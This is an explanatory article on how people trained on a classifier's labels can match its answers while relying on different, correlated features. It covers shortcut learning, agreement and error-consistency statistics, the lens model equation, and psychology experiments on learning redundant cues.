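# Humans agreeing with a classifier's labels while relying on different features

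## What does it mean to match a classifier's labels for different reasons?

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a set of categories, for example a photograph to a species or a scan to a diagnosis. People who study enough examples with the classifier's labels may start to label new examples as it does, without necessarily relying on the same property. When two properties of the examples nearly always occur together, a person can learn one while the model uses the other, and their answers will be almost the same. Few experiments test this directly, but related research comes from the psychology of category learning, work on the unintended regularities that neural networks learn, and machine teaching, which uses an algorithm to choose or alter the examples from which someone learns.

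Suppose a classifier sorts 100 photographs of mushrooms by gill spacing alone, putting the fifty with crowded gills in category A and the fifty with widely spaced gills in category B. In this batch, 48 of the mushrooms in A happen to have red caps and two have brown, while 48 of those in B have brown caps and two have red. A woman studies the labelled photographs and notices only the caps. She calls red-capped mushrooms A and brown-capped mushrooms B, and agrees with the classifier on 96 of the 100. She then labels twenty new photographs, ten of mushrooms with red caps and widely spaced gills and ten of mushrooms with brown caps and crowded gills, and agrees with the classifier on none of them. A person guessing at random would have agreed on about ten, so she must have been consistently applying a different rule.

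The *learner* is the person being taught, here the woman. A *feature* is any property of an input that a learner or a classifier can base a label on, such as cap colour, gill spacing or the moss in the background. A *cue* is a feature that predicts the label in the examples shown. Colour and spacing are both cues in this batch, and they are *redundant cues* because either one is enough to label nearly every photograph. Colour is also a *shortcut* because it gives the right labels on photographs like those in the lesson but fails once it stops correlating with gill spacing. The word comes from research on neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Usage varies a little, and *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training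 Dynamics* (Murali, Puli and colleagues) counts only some spurious correlations as shortcuts.

*Label agreement* is the share of items on which learner and classifier give the same label, here 96%. *Feature reliance* is how far a label would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed fixed. For a feature with two values, we can measure reliance as the share of items for which f(x) and f(x′) differ, where f(x) is the label that someone gives to item x, and x′ is the same item with only that feature switched. If we switch the colour of every cap in the batch, the learner changes all 100 of her labels and the classifier changes none. Her reliance is 1 on colour and 0 on spacing, while the classifier's is 0 on colour and 1 on spacing. They agree on 96% of labels even though their reliance on each feature differs as much as it can.

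*Concept alignment* is stricter and requires the learner and classifier to rely on the same features in the same way, so that they also agree when the cues conflict. Testers check for it with *diagnostic items*, which they choose because learners using different features would label them differently. The crossed mushrooms are *conflict items*, diagnostic items on which two cues point to different labels.

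People easily assume that the same answers come from the same method, so it is tempting to skip the check. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "same strategy assumption" and illustrate it with rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, although rats have crude colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The paper's source for this story is a personal communication, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the same argument, opens with four pigeons whose combined answers classified breast cancer with 99% accuracy. Few readers will infer that the birds understand tumours as a pathologist does, but that inference feels much more natural when a human learner gives the right answers.

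### Why examples never settle the rule

Two features with two values each make four kinds of mushroom. The 96 photographs in which colour and spacing go together cover only two of those kinds, red with crowded gills and brown with wide gills. A lesson made up of these photographs leaves the labels of the other two kinds open. Each could be A or B, so four different rules fit the lesson without a single mistake. Three of them are these:

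| Rule | Fit to the 96 photographs | Red cap, wide gills | Brown cap, crowded gills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A if the gills are crowded | perfect | B | A |
| A if the cap is red | perfect | A | B |
| A only if the cap is red and the gills are crowded | perfect | B | B |

The remaining rule assigns A if either condition holds.

Putting the four exceptional photographs back into the lesson may not correct the learner's colour rule. A lesson of twenty photographs, drawn at random from the 100, has about a 40% chance of containing none of the four. A learner who does see them can keep her colour rule and memorise them as exceptions. Showing her many crossed mushrooms would rule out the colour rule, but photographs have more than two properties, and the same problem can arise with each further property. With ten two-valued features, there are 1,024 possible kinds of input. A lesson that shows 100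 different kinds leaves 924 unlabelled. Each of those could take either label, so 2⁹²⁴ rules fit everything the learner has seen.

Nearly all of those rules are absurd, but the learner rejects them because of her own sense of which properties matter and which rules are natural, not because the examples exclude them. Machine-learning researchers call the corresponding assumptions in a model its inductive bias, and Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that data cannot replace these assumptions. In their toy example, pictures of stars and moons can be sorted equally well by shape, number of white pixels or position in the frame. People go by shape, whereas a simple network trained on the pictures went by position. A person and a model can therefore learn different rules from the same examples, even when both label every example correctly.

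### The basic teaching experiment

In the usual experiment, the learner sees an example, chooses a category and is then shown the label that counts as correct. After a series of these trials, the feedback stops and the learner labels new items. New items from the same source as the training examples are *ordinary test items*, and the woman who looks at caps would still score about 96% on them. Some experimenters also test the learner before training, to separate what she learned from what she already knew. The learner can also be a neural network, called a *student network*.

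What an experiment can show depends on where its feedback comes from. *Model labels* are the categories the classifier assigns, right or wrong. *Reference labels* are the categories the experimenter treats as correct, based on experts, records or a rule the experimenter made up. Suppose a mycologist disagrees with the mushroom classifier about three of the 100 photographs. People trained on model labels would be taught the classifier's answers for those three, including its mistakes, while people trained on the mycologist's labels would be taught hers. The feedback would be identical for the other 97. An experiment that uses only reference labels can show that people learned the task, but it is weak evidence about whether they would learn anything peculiar to a model.

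Scoring raises the same issue. The learner's accuracy is how often her answers match the mycologist's, and her label agreement is how often they match the classifier's. Neither score determines the other. If she matches the classifier on 96 of 100 photographs and the classifier matches the mycologist on 97, her accuracy could be anywhere from 93% to 99%, below or above the classifier's, depending on how many of her four disagreements with it are on photographs it got wrong. Nobody could tell from either score that she had been looking at caps.

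In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system that plays chess far above human level, and taught them to grandmasters. They tested the players before the teaching and again afterwards on unseen positions. The correct answer was always AlphaZero's move, which plays the part of a label here. One grandmaster picked AlphaZero's move but missed part of the idea behind it. Others named the move but didn't choose it. A score based only on the chosen move gives the first player full credit despite the partial understanding, and gives the others no credit for having found the move.

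### Learning from a model by studying it

Someone who only wants mushrooms sorted can run the classifier without caring what any human has learned from it. The question matters when people hope to learn from a model instead of deploying it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger (evhub), describes that hope. It gives Hubinger's own interpretation of the thinking of Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Olah worried that AI safety researchers had too readily accepted that someone would build agents, systems that act in the world directly. The alternative, "microscope AI", is to train a predictive model on a body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it learned, and use those insights to inform human decisions. Hubinger reports that Olah compared using Google Translate with having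 an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. Olah thought microscope AI was unlikely to be competitive with agents, and put more weight on other uses of interpretability.

The plan works only if people acquire the same knowledge the model has, and a learner who relies on a substitute cue has not done so. The mushroom classifier uses a regularity about gills, but the woman learns one about caps, which may fail in the next wood. Her 96% would still pass for a successful transfer. Olah also expected that models beyond roughly human level would move from crisp human concepts to equally crisp but alien ones. If he is right, substitution should become more likely, because a person can hardly attend to a feature for which she has no concept, but can easily attend to a familiar one that goes along with it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov,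 Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint of this shift. It found that the early layers of a network that plays at grandmaster level encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50% to 65% in its deeper layers.

The people who inspect a model can make the same substitution. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists telling explanations that reflect a model's computations from artefacts of human-imposed narratives as a key challenge. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes its own work on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Based on earlier research, the team expected methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, to be the main signal, and the model's internal representations did encode methylation accurately. But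 when the team traced which components drove the diagnoses, nine accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Had the researchers stopped at the first finding, they could have concluded that the model relied on the feature they expected. A simple classifier using fragment length alone then scored 0.78 on a separate cohort of 25 people, against 0.55 for methylation alone, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few people, the uncertainty is wide (0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length). Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease, so a person could correctly identify what this model uses and still be wrong about Alzheimer's.

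### Three failures that look alike from outside

A learner can fall short of the classifier's rule by using a different feature, by memorising the examples, or by using the right feature and making mistakes with it. Straight after the lesson these are hard to tell apart, because all three produce high scores. Here is how three such learners would do on the mushrooms, assuming that the memoriser guesses whenever she does not recognise a photograph and that the careless learner misreads the gills once in 25 times, whatever the colour of the cap:

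| Learner | Photographs from the lesson | Ordinary test items | Conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by cap colour | 96% | about 96% | 0% |
| Remembers the photographs | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Goes by gill spacing, with slips | about 96% | about 96% | about 96% |

New photographs are enough to expose a learner who has memorised the old ones. Geirhos and colleagues likewise distinguish overfitting in neural networks, which fails on fresh data from the same source, from shortcuts, which fail only when the kind of data changes. Their classification covers decision rules, so it has no category for a good rule applied badly. People often apply good rules badly, and on ordinary test items they can score the same as someone relying purely on a shortcut. Looking at which items each learner gets wrong can help tell them apart. The learner who goes by colour misjudges the mushrooms with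 unusual caps, while the careless learner misjudges blurred photographs and borderline gills. But in a test of 100 photographs, there are only four errors from each learner to compare.

Real learners also mix these strategies. A woman who goes by colour and has memorised the four exceptions scores 100% on the lesson, about 96% on ordinary test items and 0% on conflict items, so a learner can have a perfect record in training while using the wrong feature. Another may look at the gills but let cap colour influence her when the spacing is hard to judge. She will score below 96% on conflict items, and the size of the drop roughly measures how much she relies on colour.

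Practice is a sensible remedy for slips, but it does much less for the learner who goes by colour, because feedback on ordinary photographs confirms her rule 24 times in 25. Geirhos and colleagues similarly say that a student who does well on multiple-choice exams by learning the chapter by rote is unlikely to change how he studies while he keeps getting good grades.

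## How much does agreement on ordinary examples reveal?

A person who sorts mushrooms by cap colour can disagree with a classifier that sorts them by gill spacing only when the two features indicate different labels. How often this happens depends on the correlation between the features, r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. A tester who knows r can work out how often the person and the classifier will agree.

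When two cues each have two values that appear equally often, their correlation r determines how often they agree. If each cue is scored +1 when it points to A and −1 when it points to B, the product of the two scores is +1 for an item on which the cues agree and −1 for an item on which they conflict. Because the cues are balanced, r is the average of these products. If the cues agree on a share p of the items, then r = p − (1 − p), so p = (1 + r)/2. In the mushroom batch, p is 0.96, so r is 0.92. If a learner uses one cue and a classifier uses the other, a correlation of 0.9 produces 95% agreement between them even though they have no feature in common.

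Many features, such as the distance between gills, vary by degrees. Suppose the two cues are jointly normal with correlation r, so that each follows a bell curve, and the learner and classifier each split their own cue at its mean. If the items are plotted as points and the plot is rescaled until the cloud of points is round, each rule is a straight line through the centre, and the two lines meet at an angle of arccos(r). The rules disagree only on points in the two opposite wedges between the lines. These wedges cover arccos(r)/π of the circle, so the rules agree on 1 − arccos(r)/π of the items. At r = 0.9, the lines meet at about 26 degrees, which is 14% of 180, so the rules agree on about 86% of the items.

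| Correlation between the cues | Agreement, two-valued cues | Agreement, normal cues split at their means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 95.5% |

Agreement is lower for graded cues because even a small mismatch between the cues can lead to different labels for an item near a dividing line. Disagreements therefore tend to involve borderline items, which a tester would expect even a careful learner to mislabel sometimes.

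High agreement rules out some explanations. A learner who relies only on a cue that matches the classifier's label on 75% of items cannot reach 96% agreement, except by luck on a short test. The learner could still be using any two-valued cue that correlates with the classifier's cue at about 0.92 or more. There may be only one such cue in a tidy laboratory task, but there may be many in photographs, where the background, the lighting and the camera can all correlate with the species.

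### How long a test has to be

If colour and spacing conflict on 4% of mushrooms, a randomly drawn photograph has a 96% chance of producing no disagreement, and n such photographs have a 0.96ⁿ chance of producing none. That chance is 44% for 20 photographs and 13% for 50. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, 0.96ⁿ must be below 0.05, so n must exceed ln(0.05)/ln(0.96), or about 73.4, and the tester needs 74 photographs. If the cues conflicted on only 1% of mushrooms, she would need 299.

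Finding a disagreement doesn't show why it happened, though. The careless learner, who uses the gills but makes mistakes on 4% of items, will probably also have disagreed within 74 photographs, and after 10,000 both learners' agreement would still be about 96%.

Only the pattern of their disagreements distinguishes the colour learner from the careless learner. All of the colour learner's disagreements fall on mushrooms with conflicting cues. The careless learner makes mistakes regardless of colour, so only 4% of hers do. If the tester initially considered the two learners equally likely, one disagreement on such a mushroom makes the colour learner 25 times as likely as the careless one, and two make the colour learner 625 times as likely.

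This assumes that the tester already suspects colour. Suppose instead that she has a list of 100 properties, each of which conflicts with the classifier's label on 4% of items, independently of the others. Whatever caused a disagreement, about four of those properties will conflict on that item by chance. If she only counts properties that conflict in both of two disagreements, the expected number of false leads drops to 0.16, but she now needs 117 photographs for a 95% chance of seeing two disagreements. And if the learner's cue isn't on the list, more photographs won't add it. Building conflict items usually takes less work.

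### Shared errors

A tester can also compare errors without listing any properties. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency, a measure for comparing people's errors with those of neural networks. It needs reference labels because it counts each answer only as right or wrong. Two judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ whose errors are independent will both be right on p₁p₂ of the items and both be wrong on (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If each is 90% accurate, they will match by chance on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of the items.

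Suppose they actually match on 90%. Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard statistic for agreement between raters, expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple way to read this number. It models a second judge who copies the first on some items and answers independently on the rest, and proves that when both are equally accurate, κ equals the share of copied answers. Two equally accurate judges with a κ of 0.44 therefore match as often as they would if one copied the other 44% of the time.

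Here is what the same example looks like over 100 items:

| | Independent errors | Judges who match on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 85 |
| Only one right | 18 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 5 |

Shared successes rise by only a twentieth, while shared errors rise from one to five. Shared errors are the stronger evidence because competent judges tend to agree on correct answers anyway. Two people who know their mushrooms will both recognise a common species, whichever features they looked at. When they both give the same wrong name, their competence doesn't explain the match, so something must have misled them both.

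A person and a classifier can make the same mistakes without using the same feature. The photograph may be blurred, the reference label may be wrong, or the cues may be redundant. In the mushroom example, the mycologist disputes three of the classifier's 100 labels. If colour and spacing agree on all three mushrooms, the woman who goes by colour makes the same three mistakes plus four of her own, and κ is 0.58. If the three are among the four mushrooms with conflicting cues, she gets them right and errs only on the fourth, and κ is about −0.02. Her rule, the classifier's rule and their 96% label agreement are the same in both cases.

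Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat similar errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer procedures that sort a list in different steps but always return the same result. Similar errors may not even be necessary when errors are random slips. Two people who both go by gill spacing and each misread one photograph in ten at random will have a κ near zero.

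Someone who teaches people from model labels might count those labels as correct. The classifier then never errs, and Klein and colleagues prove that κ is 0 however accurate the learner is, or undefined if the learner is perfect too. Another option is to apply κ directly to the labels, for which the chance rate in a balanced two-category task is 50%. The woman then scores (0.96 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.92, which is exactly the correlation between colour and spacing. Correcting for chance doesn't remove that correlation, because red caps and crowded gills occur together more often than chance would predict.

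Error consistency has so far been better at showing that strategies differ. Geirhos and colleagues analysed how ten people and a range of image-recognition networks sorted 1,280 pictures into 16 everyday categories. Each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. κ averaged 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It reached 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. People and networks had similar accuracies on ordinary photographs, around 96%, so accuracy on those photographs did not reveal this gap. None of the people had learned from a network's labels, so the result doesn't show whether teaching would narrow it.

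The measure is also noisy. In the example with 100 items, one more shared error raises κ from 0.44 to 0.56, and one fewer lowers it to 0.33, with both accuracies unchanged. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide at 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items, and accuracies of around 75% and no higher than 90%, so that there are enough errors to compare. A test of 100 photographs on which a learner scores 96% meets neither recommendation. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of people with 52 networks on distorted photographs, people were still more consistent with each other than with the networks, but every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking.

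### The lens model equation

Psychologists who study judgement face a similar problem when they ask why a person's estimates are good or bad. Many of them use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes cues as a lens between a person and something the person cannot observe directly. A forecaster cannot see tomorrow's weather, but she can see today's temperature and rainfall, which are imperfect signs of it and often correlate with each other. In a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

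A correlation of 0.47 could mean that the psychologists relied on the wrong factors, that they applied a good rule erratically, or that the inkblots carry little information about IQ. Hammond, Hursch and Todd set out to separate such components in 1964, and Tucker proposed a reformulation in the same year. In the notation of Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, the resulting lens model equation is

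rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

The criterion is usually a fact such as a patient's IQ, but some researchers have used another person's judgements instead, so a classifier can take that place too. The equation suits graded answers. Suppose, then, that the classifier gives each mushroom a score for how strongly it belongs in A, and the learner rates the same mushrooms on a scale. The tester measures some cues and finds the weighted sum of them that best predicts the classifier's scores, and another that best predicts the learner's ratings. The terms then mean the following:

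| Term | Meaning for learner and classifier |
|---|---|
| rₐ | Correlation between the classifier's scores and the learner's ratings |
| Rₑ | How well its weighted sum predicts the classifier's scores |
| Rₛ | How well her weighted sum predicts the learner's ratings |
| G | Correlation between the two weighted sums, known as matching |
| C | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained |

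Suppose the cues are the crowding of the gills and the redness of the cap, correlated at 0.9 and both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's score depends only on crowding and the learner's rating only on redness, both without error. The best weighted sum for predicting the classifier's score has a weight of 1 on crowding and 0 on redness, and the best sum for the learner's rating has the reverse. Each sum predicts perfectly, so Rₑ and Rₛ are both 1 and the second half of the equation is zero. G is the correlation between crowding and redness, 0.9, so rₐ = 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9. If the cues are normally distributed and both the score and the rating are split into labels at the mean, the classifier and the learner agree on 86% of examples, as calculated earlier.

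Most researchers in this tradition would consider a G of 0.9 good. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgement tasks, in most of which people estimated an outcome the experimenter knew, and found a median G of 0.91 and a mean of 0.81. A learner who uses none of the classifier's cues can therefore match it about as well as people in a typical task matched the weights they were supposed to use.

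The equation can still distinguish her from a slightly erratic learner who looks at the gills, but only if the tester has measured redness. The erratic learner has the same rₐ of 0.9, but with a G of 1 and an Rₛ of 0.9. If crowding is the only cue in the analysis, both weighted sums are multiples of crowding, so G is 1 by construction. The colour learner's ratings correlate with crowding at 0.9, so her Rₛ is 0.9. She then gets the same values on every term as the erratic learner, even though she has never looked at the gills.

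C can reveal a missing cue. If the learner and the classifier both responded to background moss that the tester hadn't measured, the parts of their answers that the sums leave unexplained would correlate. Nonlinear use of the measured cues can also produce this correlation. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to infer the cue values themselves, and 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. They take this as a sign that people were using information the investigators had left out. C doesn't help with the colour learner, because crowding completely explains the classifier's scores, leaving nothing for her ratings to correlate with.

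### The same answers by a different process

When the tester has measured both cues, the weights are more informative than G. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), the psychologist Paul Hoffman considers a judge who estimates people's intelligence from their high-school rating and their father's IQ. The two cues are highly correlated, and he asks whether father's IQ could get a substantial weight even if the judge ignored it. His algebra gives it a weight of zero in the extreme case, where it correlates with her judgements only through the high-school rating. The same reasoning would give gill crowding a weight of zero for the colour learner.

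In practice the weights are harder to estimate. When cues are correlated at 0.9, random error in the ratings makes the variance of each estimated weight about five times as large as it would be with uncorrelated cues (the factor is 1/(1 − r²)), so the tester needs about five times as many items for the same precision. Hoffman also gives an example in which a second cue has no correlation with the judgements but a correlation of 0.707 with a cue that does predict them. Ordinary regression gives the second cue a weight of −0.57, and he points out that it would do so even if the judge had never had access to that cue. He proposed multiplying each regression weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgements, which gives the second cue a weight of zero.

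By "mental process" Hoffman meant only a function that connects the information to the judgements, and he considered the process adequately described once a model predicted the judgements well. He used "paramorphic" in his title because a model of this kind can reproduce a judge's answers without reproducing how she arrived at them. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) similarly distinguish predicting behaviour from explaining it. They regard predicting people's errors image by image as a much stricter test than matching their overall accuracy, but only one part of what makes a good model.

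A 1966 study by Azuma and Cronbach, summarised by Holzworth (1999) in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, gives some reason to take the distinction seriously. People had to learn a rule that was a weighted sum of several cues, but they split the problem into parts and found a separate rule for each. Correlations between cues and answers over the whole task were therefore at best a first approximation of what they were doing. Similarly, a mushroom learner who uses gills in sharp photographs and colour in blurred ones would appear to combine the two, though she may never have done so on any single photograph.

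Even if a learner uses a weighted sum, her answers may reveal little about the weights. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reviewed situations in which formulas with random weights, provided each weight had the right sign, predicted outcomes better than human judges did and even better than formulas fitted to the judges' answers. Dawes and Corrigan (1974) developed the point, and their paper became the standard reference for the finding that very different weights can predict almost equally well.

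Suppose three cues each correlate with the others at 0.5, and one person weights them 3, 2 and 1 while another weights them 1, 2 and 3. The covariance of their ratings is 23 and the variance of each is 25, so the ratings correlate at 0.92. With uncorrelated cues, the correlation would be 0.71. Rough weights are therefore good enough for prediction, but a tester may miss that a learner has the order of importance backwards, because the learner still rates ordinary items much as the classifier does. The ratings diverge on items where the first and third cues conflict. An item that scores +1 on the first cue, 0 on the second and −1 on the third gets a rating of +2 from the first person and −2 from the second.

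## When several cues predict the label, which do people learn?

Psychologists have taught learners with two perfectly redundant cues, then tested what they knew about each cue once they had stopped making mistakes. These experiments all use reference labels rather than labels from a model.

In *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification* (Trabasso and Bower, 1966), students sorted cards into two classes, Alpha and Beta. Each card showed a figure that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour, the number of lines inside it and the side on which it was open. A dot appeared above or below the figure. For 90 students, shape and dot position always went together, and either was enough to predict the class. For another 45, only shape predicted the class, and for 45 more, only dot position did. A student counted as having solved the problem after ten correct answers in a row.

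Trabasso and Bower started from a theory in which the student tests one cue at a time. She keeps a cue while it works, and after an error she picks again at random, with a higher chance of picking a salient cue. If wⱼ is the salience of cue j, her chance of picking it is

cⱼ = wⱼ / (the sum of the weights of all the cues)

When only one cue is relevant, this is also the chance that any given error will be her last. From the students' errors, Trabasso and Bower estimated this chance at 0.164 for shape and 0.095 for the dot. If the two chances add, it should be 0.259 for students who could use either cue. It was 0.239, which is not significantly different. These students made 4.1 errors on average, compared with 5.9 for students who could use only shape and 10.1 for those who could use only the dot.

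A redundant cue can therefore make a lesson easier even if nobody uses both cues. If each student settles on only one, about 63% should solve the problem by shape (0.164/0.259) and the rest by the dot. Both groups would give the same answers on the cards in the lesson. Error counts can't confirm this split, because they show when a student solved the problem but not which cue the student used.

### Learning one cue or both

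Some learners end up knowing both cues, which is hard to explain if people test one cue and then stop looking. In their 1968 book *Attention in Learning*, Trabasso and Bower proposed that a learner considers a sample of several cues at once. Clement (1972), in *Evidence for serial learning of multiple cues in concept identification*, describes how this model works. Suppose a learner has size, colour and shape in her sample, sees a large blue triangle, and finds out that it is an A. She provisionally treats large, blue and triangular as signs of A. If the next card is a small blue triangle and she correctly answers A, she drops size and keeps the other two. If she makes an error, she draws a new sample. Eventually only relevant cues remain, and she has learned whichever of them were in her sample.

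Let s be the number of draws in a sample. Each draw picks relevant cue 1 with probability a₁, relevant cue 2 with probability a₂, and otherwise an irrelevant cue. The same cue can come up more than once. The expected shares of people who learn only cue 1, only cue 2, or both are

P₁ = a₁(1 − a₂)ˢ⁻¹ / (a₁ + a₂)

P₂ = a₂(1 − a₁)ˢ⁻¹ / (a₁ + a₂)

P₁₂ = 1 − P₁ − P₂

In the first formula, a₁/(a₁ + a₂) is the chance that the draw that leads to the solution is cue 1 rather than cue 2. The remaining factor is the chance that none of the other s − 1 draws is cue 2. Trabasso and Bower estimated a₁ and a₂ from groups with a single relevant cue, and chose s to fit the results. With the 1966 rates for shape and dot as a₁ and a₂, the formulas give these shares:

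| Cues drawn (s) | Learn only shape | Learn only the dot | Learn both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| 5 | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| 10 | 26% | 7% | 67% |

Trabasso and Bower expected learners to draw smaller samples, and so fewer of them to learn both cues, when they saw each card only briefly or had to count backwards at the same time. They also expected young children to draw smaller samples than adults.

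One of their own results didn't fit the original model. In a task with geometric figures, 17% of people knew both cues after ten correct answers in a row. With 50 further trials, the share was 46%. The model implies that the share should have stayed the same, because a learner who makes no errors never draws a new sample. They revised the model so that a learner who answers correctly can still replace a cue that the card has just ruled out. This lets the share of two-cue learners grow with practice, but it adds two adjustable probabilities, which make the model easier to fit to almost any such increase.

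Extra practice therefore helps some people find a second cue even when their answers are already perfect, but more than half of the learners still did not know both cues after 50 extra trials.

### When people find the second cue

Clement tested whether people learn two predictive cues together or one after the other. He showed 92 students slides that varied in background colour, shape, the direction of some lines and the position of a dot, each with two possible values. Two of these features always went together and predicted whether a slide was an Alpha or a Beta, and the other two were irrelevant. The relevant pair varied between students, and everyone continued until they had given 15 correct answers in a row.

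Half of the students worked without interruption. The other half pressed a button when they thought they had the answer, stated their rule, and then carried on to the same criterion without hearing whether the rule was right. To find out what the students knew, Clement asked them to write down the rule and to classify slides that showed only one feature, such as a circle. By their written answers, the groups compared as follows:

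| Group | Time of test | Knew one cue | Knew both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interrupted | After 15 correct in a row | 28 | 18 |
| Stopped at their solution | When they thought they had the answer | 41 | 5 |
| Stopped at their solution | After 15 correct in a row | 27 | 19 |

So 14 students in the second group found another cue after they believed they had solved the problem. The interruption probably didn't prompt them to look, since almost as many people in the uninterrupted group learned both cues. Clement concluded that most people test one cue at a time. If they had been considering both from the start, more of them should have known both when they stopped.

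Clement also found that, within the interrupted group, people who learned both cues had solved the problem with fewer errors than those who learned one, which complicates this reading. He thought this was probably chance, but accepted that it would cast doubt on his main finding if stopping people, or warning them that they would have to stop, had changed their strategy. People who learned both cues also took longer to answer, even before their last error. The extra time may have let them notice more, or they may have been slower and more thorough in general. Clement suggested testing this by varying how long people could look at each slide.

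The written rules and the single-feature slides matched on which cues a student had learned for 84 of the 92 students. Six of the other eight wrote down one cue but could classify slides by either, so the written rules slightly understated what students had learned.

If a classifier had used only one of the two relevant features, all 92 students would have agreed with it on at least 15 slides in a row. If the 28 one-cue learners in the uninterrupted group had split evenly between the two features, 14 of the 46, or 30%, would have known only the feature that the classifier did not use. The 18 who knew both might not have matched the classifier on slides where the two features suggested different labels. A student who knows that circles are Alphas and that red slides are Alphas could still give a blue circle either label.

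### Which cues people look at

Matsuka and Corter (2008), in *Observed attention allocation processes in category learning*, measured which cues people consulted while they were learning. In their second experiment, 26 people diagnosed fictitious patients with one of four diseases. The screen listed four types of symptom for each patient but hid the details, which people uncovered one at a time by clicking. Two of the symptom types each identified the disease perfectly, and the other two did not help. Each person saw each of 12 patients eight times, for 96 trials.

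By the sixth of the eight rounds, people were right just over 90% of the time. Most of them had come to spend most of their viewing time on one of the two predictive symptoms. Matsuka and Corter called the symptom a person viewed longer that person's "dominant" symptom. This definition guarantees some gap in viewing time between the two, but it doesn't explain why the share of time people spent on the dominant symptom rose significantly over the experiment.

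This was a problem for ALCOVE, RASHNL and SUSTAIN, three well-known computer models of category learning that learn how much attention to give each dimension of the items. In Matsuka and Corter's simulations, these models predicted roughly equal attention to the two symptoms, because both were equally useful and appeared together equally often. A different model, RULEX, tries simple one-feature rules first and predicts that people will concentrate on one symptom.

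But Matsuka and Corter doubted that people were only testing simple rules. Among the 13 people who saw four patients on the screen at once, five switched from favouring one symptom to favouring the other during the experiment, and a learner with a rule that works has no reason to switch. People also still looked occasionally at the less favoured symptom, although some of those views may have been stray clicks. Their other explanation is that people look for a low-effort way to get the right answer and stop looking once they find one.

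The method may have exaggerated this tendency, because clicking on a cell takes effort, whereas a feature like the colour of a mushroom's cap can be seen without clicking. Matsuka and Corter point out that eye movements take effort too, and cite an eye-tracking study by Rehder and Hoffman in which most people looked at everything early on and later looked only at the relevant dimensions. That study supports the idea that people generally narrow their attention, but it is weaker evidence that they would choose between two equally good cues when both are visible.

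Viewing time is also an imperfect measure of what people knew. After each diagnosis, the program showed all of the patient's symptoms for two seconds along with the correct disease, so people could have learned about symptoms they rarely looked up.

In one condition of their first experiment, each of the four diseases had its own telltale symptom, each of a different type. A learner who checked everything would uncover all four cells, while one who stopped at the first telltale symptom would need 2.5 on average. Of the 12 people who learned the task well while seeing four patients at once, eight uncovered about 2.5 cells or fewer in the final round. These eight seem to have used different features for different diseases. A learner can therefore rely on the same features as a classifier for one category and use substitutes for another.

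### Overshadowing and blocking

Conditioning researchers distinguish two kinds of competition between cues. In *overshadowing*, people learn less about a cue because another cue accompanies it, as the mushroom learner would if she overlooked the gills because the caps are more striking. In *blocking*, people have already learned that one cue predicts the outcome, and then learn little about a second cue that appears alongside it. This would happen if she overlooked the gills because an earlier lesson had taught her to go by the caps.

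The best-known account of both effects is the Rescorla–Wagner model, named after the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. In a simplified form, each trial changes the strength V of a cue by

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

Here α is the cue's salience, λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. People learn only to the extent that the outcome surprises them.

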